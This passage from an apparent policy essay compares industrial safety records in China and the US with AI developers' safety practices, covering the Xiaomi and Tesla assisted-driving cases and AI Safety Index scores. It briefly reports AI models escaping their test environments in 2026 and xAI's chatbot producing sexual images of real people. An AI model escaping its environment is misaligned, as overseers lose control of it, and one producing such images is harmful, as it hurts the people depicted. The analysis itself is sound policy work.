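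Penalties also do little to carry safety habits from industry to AI. Chinese prosecutors can charge a chemical plant manager for some dangerous practices before an accident happens, but no comparable rule covers a developer who never checks whether a model helps people make weapons. American workplace fines are too small to influence a large company much. OSHA sought $115,850 from the rocket maker SpaceX over a crane collapse in Texas, according to ISHN's *OSHA investigating fatal fall at SpaceX Starbase*. SpaceX, which is contesting the fine, raised about 650,000 times that amount when it went public in June 2026.

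Shared managers are the most plausible link between industrial and AI safety practices, and the clearest example is American. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which merged with his AI company xAI in February 2026, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported. In 2025, the injury rate at Starbase, SpaceX's site in Texas, was more than five times the national average for comparable factories, according to the Texas Observer's *Worker’s Death at SpaceX Factory Followed Hundreds of Injuries in Recent Years*. xAI got an F in the AI Safety Index.

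If habits did pass between SpaceX and xAI, they probably came from Musk and not from the factory. An engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, five months before the merger and shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). But workplaces with the same boss can still differ. SpaceX's factory in California has more than twice as many employees as Starbase and less than half its injury rate.

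The nearest Chinese equivalent is Xiaomi, which makes phones, cars and language models under one chief executive, Lei Jun. The index doesn't cover Xiaomi, so there is no score to compare with its record with cars.

### Assisted driving in China

Cars are the closest case of direct transfer, because the same company builds the car and is responsible for the AI that helps steer it. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at about 116 km/h in assisted-driving mode on a highway in Anhui province when it detected that roadworks had closed its lane. According to Xiaomi, the car sounded a warning, the driver took over, and the car hit a concrete barrier one second later. Three university students died. According to Oman Observer's *China delays production of self-driving cars* (2025), censors had suppressed news of earlier assisted-driving accidents, but this story spread too quickly for them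 to suppress.

TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) reported that Xiaomi's shares fell 21 percent on 7 April, nine days after the crash. American tariffs sent the whole Hong Kong market down about 13 percent that day, so the crash explains only part of Xiaomi's fall.

Within three weeks, the industry ministry summoned nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for assistance features, GDN Online reported. It also barred companies from testing unfinished systems on customers, or changing the software in cars already sold, without approval (ETSC, *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems*, 2025). In December 2025 it approved only two of nine applications to sell cars that drive themselves while a person is ready to take over. Both approvals cover only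 taxis on a few stretches of highway, and the taxis may not change lanes under computer control.

Binding technical standards took longer. A mandatory standard for assisted driving takes effect on 1 January 2027, 21 months after the crash. By then, most new Chinese cars will have such systems, as 70 percent of those sold in 2026 already do (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). TechNode reports that a separate standard for more automated cars follows in July 2027.

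Meanwhile, regulators had begun to worry about how quickly companies develop cars. Chinese carmakers take about two years to develop a new model, compared with three to five for established foreign rivals, and AI could cut the Chinese figure to 18 months, according to NDTV's *China Is Developing Cars So Quickly That Regulators Fear Safety Risks*. Some carmakers have saved time by replacing physical tests with simulations. One company ran only 2,000 of 10,000 door-handle tests physically and simulated the rest (China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026)).

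In August 2026 the Chinese government began a year of inspections, some of them unannounced. In October it proposed that carmakers test innovative designs through two winters and a summer, and use simulations only where they work as well as road tests. According to Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for Cars* (2026), the draft would also stop carmakers from relying on their suppliers' reports for driver-assistance systems.

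This is better evidence for the accident argument than coal mining or toxic toothpaste because it is recent and involves AI, and because Chinese executives themselves complain that rivals use customers as test drivers. But competition explains it at least as well as national character. Li Shufu, chairman of the carmaker Geely, said it was "not really possible to ask anyone to slow down" because everyone was racing to get ahead. American AI developers gave much the same reason for loosening their pause pledges.

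Foreign companies also speed up when they work in China. Renault developed an electric Twingo there in 21 months, a company record, and Volkswagen took 24 months to develop a model with the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. So the speed seems to come from the Chinese market and its suppliers rather than the company's nationality. This still supports a weaker form of the accident argument, in which location matters because companies in the same market face the same rivals.

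### The American counterpart

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect poor camera visibility or gave no warning until just before impact.

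The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began work on a software update the day after reporting it. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to under-report crashes.

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 and moved it to the next stage in March 2026. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) notes that the agency must complete this stage before it can seek a recall. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, found in federal records that the government had partly blacked out. The US, like China, keeps some information about crashes secret.

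American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began a commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of the car's certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

The Chinese regulator has acted faster on assisted driving and asked for more in advance, but strict regulation doesn't necessarily lead to safe products, at least not straight away. Chinese cars did worse than Tesla's in a test that Chinese state television broadcast in July 2025. Slightly fewer than half of 36 models avoided a crash when they met trucks near a construction site at night, and only the two Teslas were reliable across a wide range of situations.

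### How the hazards differ

The Chinese government could respond quickly to the SU7 crash because everyone could see what had happened. The crash had three victims, a known location and a record of the last seconds. Most industrial accidents are similarly visible, and they happen often enough that a mine inspector can tell within a few years whether a new rule has saved lives.

The worst AI failures may offer none of these advantages. If a model helped somebody make a pathogen, the outbreak might begin months later in another country, and investigators might never learn that the person had used a model, let alone which one. The developer couldn't recall the model's weights if they were public, whereas Tesla and eight other carmakers can still fix the door handles on more than 4.27 million cars in China's largest vehicle recall.

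As with China's reactors, a long run without a disaster proves little about the safety of AI. If 100 model releases pass without a catastrophe, and each carried the same independent risk, that risk could still be as high as 3 percent per release. At 3 percent, the chance of 100 safe releases in a row is about 5 percent.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that some industrial dangers, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, took decades to come to light. Those cases suggest that industry also learns badly when harm is slow and hard to trace. And some AI failures are immediate and obvious. OpenAI researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model, and it learned overnight to produce hateful and sexual text. This was the kind of human error that happens in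 any factory, and it did no harm because the model stayed inside the company.

Several lessons from industry still apply to AI. One is to keep the people who check safety independent of those who profit from production, as China did with its mines and railways. Another is to study near misses. When models broke out of their test environments in 2026, they did little lasting damage, but the escapes exposed faults that could be more serious in a stronger model. Hendrycks and colleagues add that accidents in complicated systems are inevitable, so organisations should focus on keeping small ones from growing. They also stress that staff must be able to raise concerns without fear of punishment.

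Of the practices used in industrial safety, counting accidents carries over worst to AI. China made its mines safer partly by setting ceilings on deaths and punishing officials when deaths exceeded them. The same method would reward an AI company for every year without a catastrophe, including years when it was only lucky. Governments also cannot wait for disasters before writing rules for AI, as they often did in aviation.

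AI developers also need to think like attackers, which most factories don't require. People deliberately look for ways round a model's refusals, whereas a hazard like gas in a mine involves no intent. An engineer from an excellent chemical plant would still have to learn this way of thinking, so even good industrial habits would only partly prepare developers for AI.

### A rough test with nine companies

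The AI Safety Index allows a crude check. If industrial safety predicted AI safety, countries with fewer workplace deaths should have higher-scoring developers.

| Country | Published workplace deaths per 100,000 workers (2023) | Companies in the index | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.2 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| United States | 3.5 | 5 | 1.78 | 0.65 to 2.66 |
| France | About 3.6 | 1 | 0.33 | One company |

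Based on the published rates, China should rank first of the three countries, but it ranks second. The true Chinese rate is probably higher, but correcting it doesn't fix the forecast. If it were above the French rate, China should rank last. Only a Chinese rate between 3.5 and 3.6 would produce the right order. Even a match would be weak evidence, because three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

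The scores also vary widely among American companies. Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the 1.04-point gap between the American and Chinese averages. Knowing that a company is American therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether it resembles Anthropic or xAI. But this comparison somewhat understates how much nationality might explain, because it compares a gap between extremes with a gap between averages.

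A fairer check is how often chance alone would put the Chinese companies this low. Of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight American and Chinese companies, only three give an average score of 0.74 or lower. If nationality had nothing to do with the scores, a result this bad for China would come up about 5 percent of the time, so the difference between the countries is probably not just luck.

The gap between the American and Chinese companies may still have nothing to do with factory accidents. The top three companies are American, but they are also rich, build the most capable models and keep their main models closed. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, only a quarter of a point above the three Chinese companies. The index's nine companies are too few, and combine these traits in too few ways, to separate the effect of nationality from those of money, capability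 and openness. For example, no Chinese company in the index is as rich and as far ahead as Google.

The Institute also chose the nine companies rather than drawing them at random. Adding Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent could move the Chinese average either way. France's average is Mistral's score alone, so it could reflect either a French habit or one company's choices.

### Other predictors of developer conduct

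Six other explanations make predictions about individual companies. The table applies them to xAI, Mistral and Z.ai, which come from three countries and all scored below 1.

| Predictor | xAI (0.65) | Mistral (0.33) | Z.ai (0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' beliefs | Little care | Little care | Unclear |
| Legal pressure | Some tests for catastrophic risks | The same, if its models are advanced enough | Care over content, little over weapons |
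| Liability | Care over harm to identifiable people | Less care, since customers decide how to use the models | Some care, since Chinese courts look for fault |
| Distance from the frontier | Little care, to catch up | Little care | Little care, but more as it gets closer |
| Open-weight business model | More control, since its main models are closed | Less control | Less control |
| Computing power | Plenty of testing | Some testing | Little testing |

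Leaders' beliefs match the safety practices of xAI and Mistral well. Musk told xAI's staff in February that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). A former employee said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). But Musk has also warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and those warnings alone would have led readers to expect xAI to be among the most careful developers. A leader's opinion of safety measures seems to predict a developer's practices better than how dangerous the leader says AI is.

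Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called extreme risks "still science fiction", according to the news report *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He said of military customers that choices about deployment and usage "are not our business" (AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026)). Both remarks are consistent with Mistral publishing few safety tests. Yet he accepts that current models, including Mistral's, can find weaknesses in software (The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*), which would be a good reason to test them. Less is known about the views of Z.ai's leaders, though the GLM-5.3 delay suggests that they take hacking seriously.

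Legal pressure predicts safety practices better than the overall scores suggest, because xAI and Z.ai each outscored the other in the areas their laws cover. xAI faces Californian and European rules on catastrophic risks, and it scored slightly higher than Z.ai on risk assessment (D- against F) and safety frameworks (D against D-). Chinese law concentrates on content, and Z.ai scored far higher than xAI on current harms (C- against F).

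Mistral doesn't fit, because it got an F in all three areas despite being subject to European law. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission also couldn't impose fines until two months after the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

The threat of lawsuits didn't stop xAI's chatbot from making sexual images of real people, although liability should make a company most careful about harm to people who can sue. Lawsuits may still change xAI's conduct now that the victims are known. They are less likely to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and the victims might never learn which model was involved.

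Distance from the frontier correctly predicts that all three companies would trail Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on safety, but not how the three would rank among themselves. Z.ai's conduct also changed as its models caught up. It delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights when the model came close to Anthropic's best at finding software flaws. A company with a weak model may skip safety tests simply because it doesn't expect them to find anything.

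Releasing open weights does not predict these scores well, since xAI keeps its main models closed and still scored below Z.ai. Selling abroad may even make open developers more cautious, because foreign customers have to trust the models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of an AI conference in Shanghai, describes foreign demand as the main source of growth for Chinese developers, since chatbots earn little in China.

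Several people in the Chinese industry told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with too little computing power for testing, and that developers short of resources are more likely to cut corners. This is probably partly true, since testing an agent on thousands of long tasks takes a lot of computing time. ByteDance considered computing power important enough to promise its new safety department a share comparable to what its model builders get.

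But the people making the argument also want the restrictions lifted. xAI has some of the world's largest computing centres but scored lower than Z.ai, so having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee careful testing. Graylin and colleagues also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. A laboratory with that attitude might well use any extra chips to build a more capable model.

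Changes over time can help compare these explanations, because a company's nationality and its country's industrial history stay nearly the same from year to year. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's score on the index fell from 1.23 to 0.65 between the summer 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while Z.ai's rose from 0.62 to 0.88. Some of the indicators changed between editions, but national habits can't easily explain why the two companies moved in opposite directions. If legal pressure matters, Mistral's score should rise now that Europe can impose fines. If scarce computing power is the main obstacle, Chinese developers should publish more tests as they get more chips.
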